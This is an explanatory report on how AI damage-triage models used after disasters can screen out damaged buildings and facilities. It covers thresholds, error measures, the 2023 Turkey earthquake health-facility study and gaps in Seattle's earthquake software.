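# Human oversight of AI triage in disaster response: the risk of screening out sites that need attention

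## How AI damage triage works and how it misses sites

Triage means sorting cases by apparent need when there are too few people to examine them all at once. Hospitals triage patients, and emergency agencies triage buildings and neighbourhoods after an earthquake, storm or fire. According to *xBD* (Gupta, Hosfelt and colleagues, 2019), current practice calls for in-person damage assessments within 24 to 48 hours. Few agencies have enough inspectors to walk past every building in a large city in two days. In recent years the UN's satellite centre, Red Cross societies and others have therefore begun using machine-learning models to do a first sort, mostly from satellite and aerial pictures. The model marks some buildings as probably damaged, and people look at those first.

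Such a model can flag an intact building, which is a false alarm, or mark a damaged one as needing no visit or no human review. Any building marked this way, damaged or not, is a screened-out site, and a screened-out site that needed attention is a missed site. Missed sites are the harder problem for overseers because the model's output gives people no reason to visit them.

### From the picture to the visit

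Triage starts when images or reports arrive. Reports can be emergency calls, sensor readings or forms that residents fill in, but most published systems use images. Bromley, Jauer and Matias describe a system that the UN Satellite Centre (UNOSAT) built with Google and other partners. They say usable images can take from less than a day to several days to arrive. Thick cloud can make images useless.

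The software then lays building footprints, the outlines of buildings in a map layer, over the picture. It links each damage prediction to a footprint. If the map layer is years old, newer buildings have no footprint, so the software cannot flag them if they are damaged.

Next comes the score. HASTE, a platform from Microsoft's AI for Good lab, shows the mechanics well, because Robinson, Ortiz and colleagues (2026), in *HASTE*, publish each step. In the first of its two methods an analyst draws a few patches on the post-disaster picture and labels them as background, intact building or damaged building. The platform trains a small model on that one scene and has it classify every pixel. For each footprint it then computes a damage fraction:

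damage fraction = pixels predicted damaged ÷ valid pixels inside the outline

If 50 of the 200 valid pixels in an outline are predicted damaged, the outline gets a score of 0.25. The platform repeats the count with margins of 10 and 20 metres around the outline, partly to catch rubble that has fallen outside it. Even so, Robinson and colleagues say uncounted rubble is one reason maps of this type tend to miss damaged buildings. A round of labelling, training and review takes one to two hours.

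Someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system flags a building. The system flags a building that scores 0.25 if the threshold is 0.2 but screens out the same building if the threshold is 0.3. Cioppa, Blua and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging*, point out that a model with adjustable scores lets users tune the result to their needs but leaves them to decide where to set the threshold. They want the end user to set such constraints because users have different priorities. One may care most about avoiding false alarms, for example.

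Finally, the flags go to emergency managers as a map or list, and the managers send teams. This can happen quickly. During the August 2023 fire that destroyed much of Lahaina, on Maui, satellite images became available for download at 9 am Pacific time, and by 1 pm the Microsoft lab had delivered an assessment showing 1,700 damaged buildings.

People can take part at several stages of triage. In the UNOSAT system, a general-purpose model first produces a heat map of likely damage, which helps analysts decide which areas to search. The analysts label a sample of buildings in those areas, and the developers retrain the model on those labels. The retrained model then classifies the remaining buildings, and an analyst reviews and corrects the results before anyone outside receives them. This final review can correct a wrong label on a building that the analyst looks at. It is less likely to catch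 damage in an area where the original heat map showed little, if the analysts focused on other areas.

### The dataset behind most damage models

Many of these models were trained or tested on xBD, a dataset that Gupta and colleagues released in 2019 for a public competition. It contains 850,736 building outlines and pairs satellite images from before and after 19 disasters, including hurricanes, wildfires, floods, tsunamis and an earthquake in Mexico City. Annotators assigned each building one of four damage levels on the Joint Damage Scale.

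| Level | What the annotators looked for |
|---|---|
| 0, no damage | No trace of water, burning or harm to the structure or roof covering |
| 1, minor damage | Part of the building burnt, part of the roof missing, cracks, water around the building or a volcanic flow close by |
| 2, major damage | Part of a wall or the roof collapsed, a volcanic flow reaching the building, or water or mud all round it |
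| 3, destroyed | Burnt out, collapsed, under water or mud, or gone |

The scale covers only damage visible from above, so a house with wrecked interior walls under a sound roof belongs to level 0. Its makers acknowledge that it cannot be as precise as a scale meant for use on the ground. The labels also contain human error. Experts from NASA, the California Air National Guard and the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) checked random samples, found that 2 to 3% of the labels were wrong, and corrected them.

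The first model that the team trained on xBD correctly labelled 43% of the destroyed buildings and under 1% of those with major damage. It often labelled major damage as minor, but a user who only needed to know whether a building was damaged would still find those buildings. Models have improved a great deal since, but they still have difficulty with the middle of the damage scale. *On the Deployment of Post-Disaster Building Damage Assessment Tools using Satellite Imagery*, by Gholami, Robinson and colleagues, presents a faster model that they built for the Netherlands Red Cross. It got clearly better results for intact and destroyed buildings than for the two levels in between.

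Most users reduce the damage scale to two classes, so the treatment of doubtful cases depends partly on where they draw the line. HASTE's experiments count minor damage as damage. The European Union's mapping service has a "possibly damaged" class, which BRIGHT's creators suggest treating as intact when using their newer dataset. Cioppa and colleagues describe this choice as conservative. It is conservative about claiming damage but risky for deciding where to send inspectors, because it gives them a reason to skip buildings that may be damaged.

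A model also loses accuracy on disasters unlike those in its training data. On BRIGHT, which adds radar images, a standard measure of overlap between predicted and true damage classes averaged around 50% when models had training examples from the same disaster and below 40% when they did not. HASTE trains a new model for every scene largely to avoid this loss.

### Ranking, delaying and removing

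Triage software can treat the sites it does not flag in three ways. It can rank them lower on a list that people will work through to the end, delay them while flagged sites go ahead, or remove them so that nobody looks at them.

Radiology has worked this out in more detail than disaster response has. Hospitals use software that scans incoming images for signs of conditions such as stroke and moves suspicious ones to the front of the radiologist's queue. The US regulation on these devices, as FindLaw (2025) reproduces it, specifies that such a device "does not remove cases from a reading queue" and that the normal standard of care remains the default for every case. A radiologist will still read the scans that the software did not flag, though it may take longer.

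*A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), from the US Food and Drug Administration, models a single radiologist's queue with and without AI triage software. Without the software, the radiologist reads images in order of arrival. The software greatly shortens the wait for patients with the condition it targets, but it can substantially lengthen the wait for patients with other urgent conditions. The model treats a condition that has no device as if it had one that never raises a flag. Similarly, in a queue built from satellite images, a building with damage under an intact roof moves back whenever a site with visible damage moves ahead of it.

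An earlier paper from the same agency, *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (2023), calculated that triage software saves the most time where a hospital department is busy and short of staff. An emergency office is likely to be both in the week after an earthquake, so the result favours AI triage there. But the hospital comparison assumes that somebody reaches the end of the queue. In a disaster, money runs out, volunteers go home and the next storm arrives, so low-ranked sites may never be reached, even though nobody decided to exclude them.

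Whether a damage map sets priorities or screens sites out depends in practice on the people who receive it. Robinson and colleagues call their maps "prioritization aids" and say that they do not replace field validation, but an agency can still treat the unflagged areas as needing no further checks. Some agencies deliberately use AI to reduce review, as FEMA does when it uses a model to cut the number of structures its staff review.

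### Counting the errors

Suppose a town has 10,000 buildings and 1,000 of them are damaged. The prevalence, meaning the share of buildings that are damaged, would be 10%. Suppose also that the system flags 60% of the damaged buildings and 5% of the undamaged ones.

| | Damaged | Undamaged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 600 | 450 | 1,050 |
| Screened out | 400 | 8,550 | 8,950 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

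The columns give two measures of the system itself. Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of damaged sites that the system flags (600 of 1,000, or 60%). Specificity is the share of undamaged sites that it screens out (8,550 of 9,000, or 95%). The rows give two measures of what people in the field experience. Precision is the share of flagged sites that are damaged (600 of 1,050, or 57%). The false omission rate is the share of screened-out sites that are damaged (400 of 8,950, or 4.5%).

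Accuracy, though familiar, is the least useful measure here. The system classifies 600 damaged and 8,550 undamaged buildings correctly, for an accuracy of 91.5%. A system that labels every building in town undamaged would be 90% accurate without finding any of the damaged ones. Gupta and colleagues warned of this problem when they published the xBD dataset. About three quarters of its buildings are undamaged, so a model that always predicts "no damage" would be 75% accurate.

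The false omission rate can mislead as well. A manager who hears that 95.5% of the screened-out buildings are fine may be content, though the system has missed 40% of the damage. The rate depends heavily on prevalence:

false omission rate = (1 − sensitivity) × prevalence ÷ [(1 − sensitivity) × prevalence + specificity × (1 − prevalence)]

With the same system, the rate drops to 0.4% if only 100 buildings in the town are damaged and rises to almost 30% if 5,000 are. The system misses four in ten damaged buildings in both cases, so a low rate may mean that the model is good or just that the disaster was mild.

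Precision also changes with prevalence. *Prior-matched evaluation of operational Earth-observation classifiers* (Pinelo, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that searches satellite radar images for a type of underwater ocean wave. Its precision was 79% on a test set with equal numbers of images with and without waves, but 19% in operation, where about one image in twenty contains a wave. A damage model tested on a balanced sample can likewise be less precise when used in a lightly hit district.

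Raising the threshold in their service from 0.5 to 0.8 cut false alarms from 26,472 to 6,193, but it also cut sensitivity from 96% to 82%. Suppose that in the example town, lowering the threshold raises sensitivity to 80% and cuts specificity to 85%. The system now misses 200 damaged buildings instead of 400, and flags 2,150 buildings instead of 1,050. Teams make 1,100 more visits to find 200 more damaged buildings, or 5.5 visits per damaged building. Picking buildings at random from those originally screened out would take about 22. Accuracy falls to 84.5%, below that of the system that finds nothing, so anyone who chose the threshold by accuracy would have rejected this one.

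### Where the misses fall

A single sensitivity figure doesn't show which damaged buildings the system misses. Damage clusters, as when a tornado flattens one street and spares the next, so a model can score well by responding mostly to the state of the street and hardly at all to the building. *Assessing the Benefits of Combining Advanced Deep Learning Techniques* (2026) raises this concern about drone pictures of floods, where a model could reach a misleadingly high accuracy just by detecting floodwater and labelling every building in the picture accordingly.

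In *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery*, Guo, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested nine models for such shortcuts on the xBD dataset. The models gave the right damage level for 94 to 96% of buildings whose neighbours mostly had the same level. They missed between a third and a half of damaged buildings where fewer than a quarter of the neighbours within about 30 metres were damaged. The model with the best overall score ranked fifth on buildings that differed from their surroundings.

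To find out why, the researchers cut buildings out of their pictures, pasted them, pixel for pixel, into other neighbourhoods, and tested seven models on the altered pictures. They report the results without floods, because the damage scale's definition includes the water around a flooded building. The models still labelled damaged buildings as damaged in only 11 to 23% of cases after the move to an intact neighbourhood, and they labelled intact buildings moved among ruins as damaged in 73 to 87% of cases. The first result probably overstates the problem, since the same models find at least half of the real isolated cases. But the surroundings must have driven the models' decisions, because the buildings' pixels had not changed.

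A building's surroundings do not fully explain these misses. A version of the model given only the building and a thin rim around it still missed 38 to 46% of isolated destroyed buildings, perhaps because such buildings are rare in the training data and look different from the rubble fields of a destroyed district. Guo and colleagues propose adding two extra models and combining their outputs with the existing one's. This mostly helps with the opposite error, correcting many cases where intact buildings in damaged streets were marked as damaged. Even with this addition, all nine models still missed about a third or more of the isolated damaged buildings.

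How much this matters depends on the disaster. Excluding floods, only 10% of the damaged buildings in xBD stand in mostly intact surroundings. In the researchers' sample from İslahiye, a Turkish town that the February 2023 earthquakes hit hard, the share was 43%. Earthquakes can bring down one badly built block and leave the next standing, so a sensitivity figure from xBD would be a poor guide to such a town.

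### Errors that nobody reports

An inspector who visits one of the 450 intact buildings on the example list sees at once that the flag was wrong, and the false alarm wastes only a trip. Inspectors don't visit the 400 missed buildings, so those errors come to light only if an owner complains, a later survey happens to cover the street, or somebody dies. Errors like these are silent failures, which produce no signal in normal operation because nobody checks the place where they occurred.

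An agency can calculate its system's precision from the visits alone, because the teams have seen all 1,050 flagged buildings and found 600 damaged. It cannot calculate sensitivity without knowing how many damaged buildings the system missed. If 2,000 of the screened-out buildings were damaged instead of 400, sensitivity would be 23%, but the teams' reports would be the same. The agency can tell these two situations apart only by checking screened-out sites, for instance a random sample of them.

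Feedback may also push thresholds the wrong way. People complain about wasted trips the same day, but evidence of missed sites comes late and piecemeal, if at all. A manager who adjusts the system to the feedback available will therefore tend to raise the threshold and miss more sites. People who use the system's output may not catch the missed sites, because they tend to rely on that output instead of checking for themselves, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

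Some services can tolerate missed detections. Pinelo and colleagues deliberately favour precision over sensitivity because their satellite returns to the same spot every 12 days and each new version of their model reprocesses the entire archive. If the model misses a wave once, it will probably have another chance to detect it. They still require a sensitivity of at least 80%, and they note that repetition recovers chance misses but not systematic ones. After a disaster, a second image can show a building that cloud covered in the first, but it doesn't help if the damage is invisible from above. Twelve days is also too long for a person under rubble to wait.

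People can report some of the sites that a model misses. Models handle isolated damage worst, but a collapsed house in an otherwise intact street has neighbours with working telephones, so this kind of damage may be among the more likely to be reported. If a model misses a hamlet with no phone signal or road, the residents have no such way to report it.

### The comparison with manual work

These failures count less heavily against AI triage because responders would not visit every building without it either. Cioppa and colleagues report that human experts still produce most operational damage maps by reading images, which is slow, expensive and hard to scale when several disasters coincide. Bromley and colleagues write that relief operations often cannot wait for UNOSAT to finish a full area and must choose which parts it should assess first. The parts left for later also contain missed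 sites, even when no algorithm is involved.

If the agency in the example town can make 1,050 visits in the first days, it would find about 105 of the 1,000 damaged buildings by choosing at random and 600 by visiting the flagged ones. The true gain is smaller than this difference, because agencies don't send teams out at random, and officials with local knowledge who can phone and drive around would find more than 105. The gain could still be large, even with a model that misses four damaged buildings in ten.

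The manual backlog is safer in one respect, because it shows which buildings no one has reached and so supports the case for more inspectors. If a model labels one of those buildings "no damage", the building no longer counts as a reason to add inspectors, even though no one has visited it.

The other argument for AI triage is speed. Gholami and colleagues argue that in an emergency, automation is valuable mainly for its speed and less for its accuracy. In UNOSAT's tests on nine past disasters, the AI-assisted process covered seven times the area and cut the time to a first, rough assessment by a factor of six, to under a day. These are the developers' own preliminary figures, and they don't include sensitivity, the share of actual damage that the process detected. A better-documented case is the March 2023 tornado in Rolling Fork, Mississippi, where Robinson and colleagues could compare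 the results of their predecessor workflow with ground observations. The workflow took less than two hours per scene, and 86% of its flags were correct, but it missed 20% of the damaged buildings.

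## Damaged hospitals and dialysis centres missed after the 2023 Turkey earthquake

On 6 February 2023 two earthquakes struck southern Turkey and northern Syria, killing more than 55,000 people and damaging hospitals, clinics and pharmacies across a wide area. Engineers normally assess health facilities by visiting them, which often takes weeks or months, and official surveys may leave out private clinics and pharmacies. People with kidney failure usually need dialysis about three times a week, so planners have to learn within days which dialysis centres have stopped working.

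Satellite damage maps came much sooner. Robinson, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Turkey Earthquake Report*, describe building-level damage estimates for four cities that Microsoft made with Turkey's disaster agency, using images from the first three days. Ramachandran, Yadav and Schroeder (2025), in *Implementation of remote-sensing models to identify post-disaster health facility damage*, later tested how well Microsoft's model and a separate Google model identified damaged health facilities in Antakya, Kahramanmaraş and İskenderun. Each model missed four of the seven facilities that the researchers could confirm were damaged. The test took place after the emergency, so it shows what a planner relying on either map would have missed, but not whether any patient went without treatment because of a map.

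### From two maps to a list of facilities

The Microsoft model was a forerunner of HASTE and also scored each building by the share of pixels in its footprint that the model classified as damaged. Unlike HASTE, it was trained on xBD first and then on labelled patches of each city's images. The researchers counted a building as damaged if its score exceeded 40%, a cut-off they describe as a best estimate.

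UNOSAT's system uses Google's SKAI model. Google's analysts labelled images that included 500 damaged buildings, and the model learned from these and from unlabelled images. The analysts then spot-checked its output, labelled more buildings and retrained it several times. Cioppa and colleagues report that, in tests on a wildfire, the Haiti earthquakes and war damage in Aleppo, this approach nearly matched fully supervised training with only a fraction of the labels, though some biases persisted. The model still needs examples of damage, and Bromley and colleagues found that it works best with at least 500 examples per class, which some disaster areas cannot supply.

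SKAI estimated the probability that a building had major damage or was destroyed. For each city, its developers set the threshold where precision equalled recall against human labels, which means there were as many false alarms as misses. An agency that considers a missed hospital worse than a wasted trip would want a lower threshold.

The researchers then plotted health facilities on both maps. The locations of hospitals and pharmacies came from Healthsites.io, an open mapping project, and those of dialysis centres came from a Turkish kidney-medicine institute's list of addresses. Microsoft's map outlined each building, while Google's marked only each building's centre. Because some facility coordinates fell just outside the correct building's outline, the researchers also counted a facility as damaged if it was within 25 metres of the centre of a building marked as damaged on Microsoft's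 map.

The researchers started with 36 hospitals, 17 dialysis centres and 568 pharmacies. After they removed duplicates, facilities outside the range of either model and facilities they could not identify at the given coordinates, 25 hospitals, 13 dialysis centres and 454 pharmacies remained. In a live response, someone would still have to check the condition of the facilities outside the models' range.

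### Three out of seven

The researchers had no reliable information on which pharmacies were damaged. Microsoft's model flagged 46 of them and Google's flagged 17, and the study cannot show which number was closer to the truth. Sensitivity and specificity therefore rest on the 38 hospitals and dialysis centres. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|
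| Damaged hospitals flagged | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Damaged dialysis centres flagged | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| All damaged facilities flagged (sensitivity) | 3 of 7 (42.9%) | 3 of 7 (42.9%) |
| Undamaged facilities left unflagged (specificity) | 29 of 31 (93.6%) | 30 of 31 (96.8%) |

Microsoft's model screened out 33 facilities and Google's screened out 34. Four in each group were damaged, a false omission rate of about 12%. A planner who assumed the unflagged facilities were open to patients would have been wrong about roughly one in eight, and power cuts or missing staff could have closed others.

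Because the sample includes only seven damaged facilities, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 9.9% to 81.6% for both models, so either model's true sensitivity could be much higher or lower than the measured 42.9%. The intervals for specificity are 78.6% to 99.2% for Microsoft and 83.3% to 99.9% for Google. The sample is far too small to rank the models, and their identical sensitivity may well be a coincidence.

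A sample of seven damaged facilities is large enough to cast serious doubt on the idea that either map could replace visits. A model that finds 90% of damaged facilities would find three or fewer out of seven less than 1% of the time, assuming these seven were typical and the model's errors on them were independent. Ramachandran and colleagues conclude that the models are not yet sensitive enough to replace ground evaluations.

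In Direct Relief's *After disaster, AI models support rapid understanding of health facility damage* (2025), Schroeder, who works for the aid organisation, calls the models' speed and scale very impressive. He hopes that, once researchers control the main sources of error, they could assess a whole region's health-care capacity within 42 to 78 hours without sending assessors. The speed is plausible, but leaving out the assessors would be dangerous at the sensitivity his own study measured.

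### Two standards of truth

The models seem to do much better on hospitals than on dialysis centres. Ramachandran and colleagues think this is because hospitals are larger and stand further from other buildings. Microsoft's model found all three damaged hospitals and none of the damaged dialysis centres. If it were equally good at both types, the chance that its three finds would all be hospitals would be 1 in 35. This suggests a real difference, but Google's model found two hospitals and one dialysis centre, a split that could easily occur by chance.

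The researchers also judged damage differently for the two types of site. The kidney-medicine institute supplied ground reports on the dialysis centres, while two members of the research team looked at satellite images of the hospitals and agreed on whether each was damaged. The three of three hospitals that Microsoft's model found are therefore matches with human judgements that were also based on overhead images. If a hospital had serious damage that didn't show in the images, the study would count it as undamaged and score the models as correct for not flagging it. The difference in results between hospitals and dialysis centres could come from building size, the way damage was judged or luck, and this sample can't show which.

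Findings from a British-led field mission to the same earthquake zone give reason to distrust damage assessments made from satellite images. *The EEFIT Remote Sensing Reconnaissance Mission for the February 2023 Turkey Earthquakes* (Voelker, Milillo and colleagues, 2024) compared several damage maps with the Turkish environment ministry's ground data. Analysts at the European Union's Copernicus service made one of the maps by grading damage by eye from satellite images. Their map matched the ministry's data on whether a building had collapsed in 96.1% of cases, but it missed 50.3% of the buildings the ministry listed as collapsed. Microsoft's damage scores had a correlation of 0.62 with the Copernicus grades but only 0.29 with the ministry's.

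The ministry's data were also imperfect. They may have been preliminary, and surveys differ on what counts as a collapse. The mission's own field survey agreed with the ministry on whether a building had collapsed only 76.5% of the time. So the 50.3% figure is rough, but it still makes a satellite reading a weak basis for deciding that a hospital is sound. The type of image matters too. *Now you see it, Now you don't* (2025) examines this problem by comparing damage labels from drone and satellite images.

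### How a collapsed building can pass as intact

To find the sources of error, two members of Ramachandran's team examined images of 50 facilities: all 38 hospitals and dialysis centres and 12 of the pharmacies. In 13 cases, Microsoft's map had merged several small buildings into one outline, so damage to one building was averaged across all of them. Suppose three buildings of equal size share an outline, and the one with a dialysis centre in it collapses completely. The damage score is 33%, below the 40% cut-off, so the map screens out the centre. A 30% cut-off would flag the centre, but also its two intact neighbours.

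Google's map had the reverse problem in eight cases, placing several points on one building, often a large one. It could then mark a whole hospital as damaged when only one wing was. This mistake is less harmful for triage, because a hospital with a wrecked wing needs a visit anyway. Google's points also worked better for small facilities close together, such as pharmacies, which Microsoft's outlines tended to merge.

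The most surprising errors involved buildings that appeared to have been destroyed, which should be the easiest to identify. The reviewers disagreed with the models' damage assessment at 11 facilities. Six of these looked completely destroyed, but one or both models had not flagged them.

Robinson and colleagues attribute the low sensitivity in this study to rubble outside the building outlines, which Microsoft's method does not count towards a building's score. This can't be the whole explanation, because Google's model does not score buildings by counting damaged pixels inside an outline, and it missed just as many damaged facilities. Ramachandran and colleagues recommend more training on fully destroyed buildings and rubble, which would help if the models fail to recognise rubble as a collapsed building. They add that differences in the source or date of the images may explain some of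 the errors. The reviewers used images from Bing and Google Maps, which may have been taken on different days from those the model analysed.

Other damage does not show in overhead images. In Antakya, Voelker's team matched their field photographs to Microsoft's map and found that a building with very heavy damage to its sides had a score of 0%. Lowering the threshold would flag the dialysis centre in the merged outline but not this building, because any useful threshold is above zero. Elsewhere in the earthquake zone, a Global Earthquake Model field team saw buildings that residents had left because the walls were badly damaged, although many of the structural frames had little damage. A clinic in that state could be unusable but look normal from above.

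### When two models disagree

Cohen's kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Of the 492 facilities, Microsoft's model flagged 51 and Google's flagged 21. The published figures imply that the models flagged the same 13 facilities and disagreed on 46 others. They therefore agreed on 446 facilities, or 90.7%. Two models flagging facilities at random at these rates would agree on 86.3%, because both leave most facilities unflagged. The models' agreement exceeded chance by 4.4 percentage points out of a possible 13.7, which gives a kappa of 0.32 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.46), where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Researchers conventionally call a kappa of 0.32 fair agreement.

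Agreement between the two models, measured by kappa, was 0.36 in Antakya, 0.26 in Kahramanmaraş and 0.05 in İskenderun. Antakya had the most damage, which may have made it easier for both models to flag the same buildings. Direct Relief reports that the models often disagreed about facilities outside the worst-hit zones. These results fit Guo and colleagues' finding that models perform worst on damaged buildings in mostly intact surroundings, though differences in how the cities are built could also affect agreement.

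A planner could treat disagreement as a reason to look again. For the 38 facilities of known condition, the published figures imply this breakdown:

| | Facilities | Of these, damaged |
|---|---|---|
| Both models flagged | 2 | 2 |
| Only one model flagged | 5 | 2 |
| Neither model flagged | 31 | 3 |

Checking the five disputed facilities would have found two that were damaged and three that were not. A few analysts or a team with telephones could check all 46 disputed facilities on the full list. The later Microsoft platform similarly records disagreement between overlapping images as uncertainty about a building.

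Agreement between the models that a site is undamaged deserves much less trust than agreement that it is damaged. All three damaged facilities that neither model flagged were dialysis centres. The models agreed on 12 of the 13 dialysis centres, but kappa was 0 because one model flagged none of them. Both models use overhead images and have trouble with rubble, so the second can easily repeat the first one's mistake. CrisisReady (2025), the research group behind the study, says that users need to understand the differences between the models before trusting their combined outputs.

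*Evaluating Urban Building Damage of 2023 Kahramanmaras, Turkey Earthquake Sequence* offers a third map for comparison, but it used Microsoft's results to verify its radar method. The method detected 65 of the 97 buildings that Microsoft had marked as damaged in four local areas. A check limited to those 97 buildings could not have revealed any damaged building that Microsoft's model missed.

### Judging a facility by its surroundings

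Ramachandran and colleagues also tested a remedy that judges a facility by the damage in its area rather than by its own score. They divided the cities into hexagonal cells of 0.125 square kilometres, roughly 380 metres across, and calculated the share of buildings in each cell that a model marked as damaged. They counted a facility as likely to be damaged if its cell was in the top quarter by this share.

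| | Building by building | By area |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, sensitivity | 3 of 7 (42.9%) | 5 of 7 (71.4%) |
| Microsoft, specificity | 29 of 31 (93.6%) | 27 of 31 (87.1%) |
| Google, sensitivity | 3 of 7 (42.9%) | 4 of 7 (57.1%) |
| Google, specificity | 30 of 31 (96.8%) | 26 of 31 (83.9%) |

This works when a facility's neighbours are damaged too. If the model misses a collapsed clinic, the method can still flag it because the model detected damage across the street. Small errors in coordinates and outlines also matter less. With the Microsoft map, the method found five damaged sites. At most three can have been hospitals, so it must have found at least two of the four damaged dialysis centres. Kappa rose slightly, to 0.38.

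The improvement comes entirely from two more damaged facilities found on Microsoft's map and one on Google's. The new confidence intervals for sensitivity, 29.0% to 96.3% and 18.4% to 90.1%, overlap almost entirely with the old one. Including pharmacies, the number of facilities flagged also rises, from 51 to about 113 on Microsoft's map and from 21 to about 113 on Google's. Any method that flags more sites will tend to find more damaged ones, so a fairer test would lower the building-level threshold until it flagged as many sites. The researchers call for tests of different thresholds but do not make this comparison.

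Another weakness of the top-quarter rule is that it selects about a quarter of the cells however bad the disaster is. People following it would go to areas with little damage after a mild earthquake, and could miss cells with many fallen buildings after a devastating one.

The neighbourhood is the right unit for some decisions. An agency choosing where to put a field hospital needs to know where many people have lost their usual care, and an error about one pharmacy will rarely change its choice. Ramachandran and colleagues suggest looking for areas with heavy damage and many health facilities, then moving patients to nearby areas where facilities are probably intact. Established services also work at this scale. According to *Integrating post-event very high resolution SAR imagery and machine learning*, Copernicus mapped the Turkish damage mostly by city block, with building-level detail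 only in some places.

An area score is a poor guide to whether a single critical building is damaged. On Google's map, the average cell contained 98 buildings, so the collapse of one hospital would change the cell's score by about one percentage point. Microsoft's map, which divided up the same streets very differently, averaged 36 buildings per cell. A collapsed dialysis centre in an otherwise intact district would therefore stay unflagged. Conversely, if a working hospital stands among ruins, planners who mark it as damaged without calling may send patients elsewhere.

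Hospitals and dialysis centres are few enough for people to check every one. *The effect of conflict on damage to medical facilities in Mariupol, Ukraine* examined satellite images of every medical facility it had identified and verified, and grouped the building outlines of each multi-building facility into one complex. This method avoids some of the mapping errors in the Turkish study, but it can't reveal damage that isn't visible from above.

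Ground inspection can find hidden damage, but crews have to reach the building first. Direct Relief's *Which health facilities have been impacted by L.A. area fires* reports that inspectors in January 2025 concentrated on the edge of the burnt area, where they were most likely to find damage. As of 13 January, they had not assessed the main health facilities serving the area of the Eaton Fire. A damage map could have helped planners notice this gap. In the Turkish cities, planners could also have started by phoning the 38 hospitals and dialysis centres, whether or not a damage map had flagged them. They could have asked whether each centre had power, water and staff, which no damage map shows. If nobody answered, they would have had good reason to send someone.

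## Seattle's earthquake model and places absent from the data

The damage maps of the Turkish cities included scores for the health facilities in the study, though these were often wrong. Other places never get a score because they are missing from the system's data. Seattle's emergency managers found this problem in earthquake software from One Concern, a Californian start-up.

One Concern's software predicted earthquake damage from geological and structural data rather than from pictures taken afterwards. In a TIME profile of the company, Worland traces the idea to 2014. That year, co-founder Ahmad Wani and his family waited a week for rescue in a disaster, and he then returned to California to find that the Napa earthquake had struck. CityLab's *An Earthquake Response System That's Faster Than 911* (2015) describes how a small staff of dispatchers had to prioritize thousands of emergency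 calls after that earthquake. Wani argued that calls do not necessarily direct responders to the places that need them. With a prediction for each block, a city could first send search teams to the areas that were probably worst hit.

Emergency managers had good reasons to want such a model. A San Francisco official told TIME that earlier software produced a "big red blob", which was too coarse for deciding where to send anyone. In Route Fifty's *This Small California District Discovered Earthquake Risks It Never Knew It Had* (2018), a fire chief says that One Concern's simulations confirmed the trouble spots he already knew and identified new ones. Data-Smart City Solutions lists Los Angeles, San Francisco and several cities in San Mateo County among the users. However, much of this praise concerns planning and simulations, where there is no actual damage to compare with the predictions.

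In an August 2019 New York Times investigation of One Concern, Sheri Fink reported that a Seattle emergency official had found a Costco store greyed out in a simulated earthquake on the company's platform. The grey meant that the software had not analysed the store, so rescuers who relied on the results would have had no prompt to go there. The company acknowledged that the simulation missed many commercial areas because its damage calculations relied largely on residential census data.

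A census records people where they live. A block with only a warehouse store and its car park has no residents or homes, so a calculation based on housing has no data for it, even if hundreds of people are shopping there when an earthquake strikes.

The earthquake was simulated, so nobody was harmed, and developers can close a gap like this by adding commercial buildings to the data. But the official noticed the gap because he knew the store. In the first hour after a real earthquake, someone from another city could easily have overlooked a grey patch on the same map. Developers can also lose places when they change the data for a new version, so someone has to repeat the check after every update.

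Outsiders could not easily look for other gaps. Gregory Deierlein, a Stanford earthquake engineer who had consulted for One Concern, told New Hampshire Public Radio (2018) that the company's exact methods were opaque. He admired how the software took in data during an earthquake and revised its predictions within minutes, which used to take researchers years. Although these revisions can correct bad predictions, they do little for a block that the software made no prediction about.

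One Concern has since moved towards insurance and business risk. Carrier Management (2021) reported that SOMPO, a large Japanese insurer, was investing a further $45 million. According to FF News, One Concern later offered the US insurance market a score for how long a disaster might keep a business closed. An SP-Edge profile that mentions a June 2022 deal still lists a product that generates earthquake damage estimates. *One Concern Company Overview* (Carrilho, 2026) places the company under climate risk management and describes analytics that help organisations reduce disaster and climate risks. A directory entry is weak evidence, however, and does not show whether any fire department still uses the earthquake tool.

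### Why a better threshold does not help

A system has not strictly screened out a place it never considered, but the result is the same if people read the blank on the map as "no damage". However, an overseer has different options for dealing with each case.

The example town has 10,000 buildings, of which 1,000 are damaged. Suppose it also has an informal settlement that is missing from the map layer, with another 1,000 buildings, 200 of them damaged.

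| | In the data | Absent from the data | Whole town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings | 10,000 | 1,000 | 11,000 |
| Damaged | 1,000 | 200 | 1,200 |
| Damaged and flagged, original threshold | 600 (60%) | 0 | 600 (50%) |
| Damaged and flagged, lower threshold | 800 (80%) | 0 | 800 (67%) |

The developers would report a sensitivity of 60%, because they can test the system only on buildings it has scored. For the whole town the figure is 50%:

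sensitivity for the whole town = share of damaged buildings that are in the data × sensitivity among those buildings

Lowering the threshold raises only the second factor. Even if the system flagged every building on its list, it would find only 1,000 of the 1,200 damaged ones, or 83%. A random check of screened-out buildings would also miss the problem if the sample came from the same list.

A badly trained model is easier to catch than a gap in the data. GFDRR's *Responsible AI for Disaster Risk Management* (2021), a guide from the World Bank's disaster-risk facility, describes a hypothetical country whose best aerial pictures cover only the centre of the capital. Developers train a damage model on those pictures and apply it nationwide. It undercounts damage in rural areas and informal settlements, and the capital receives more than its share of aid. Anyone could check this model by inspecting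 a few dozen rural buildings and comparing their condition with their scores, but buildings that were never scored can't be checked this way.

GFDRR also warns that decision-makers can use a poor model of rare disasters for years without noticing, since decades may pass before a large one tests it. It recommends peer review and tests on past events that the developers did not use to build the model. Such tests would help with missing places only if the damage records include those places. For example, testing Seattle's software against a record of damaged homes would not have revealed a problem with how it treated shops.

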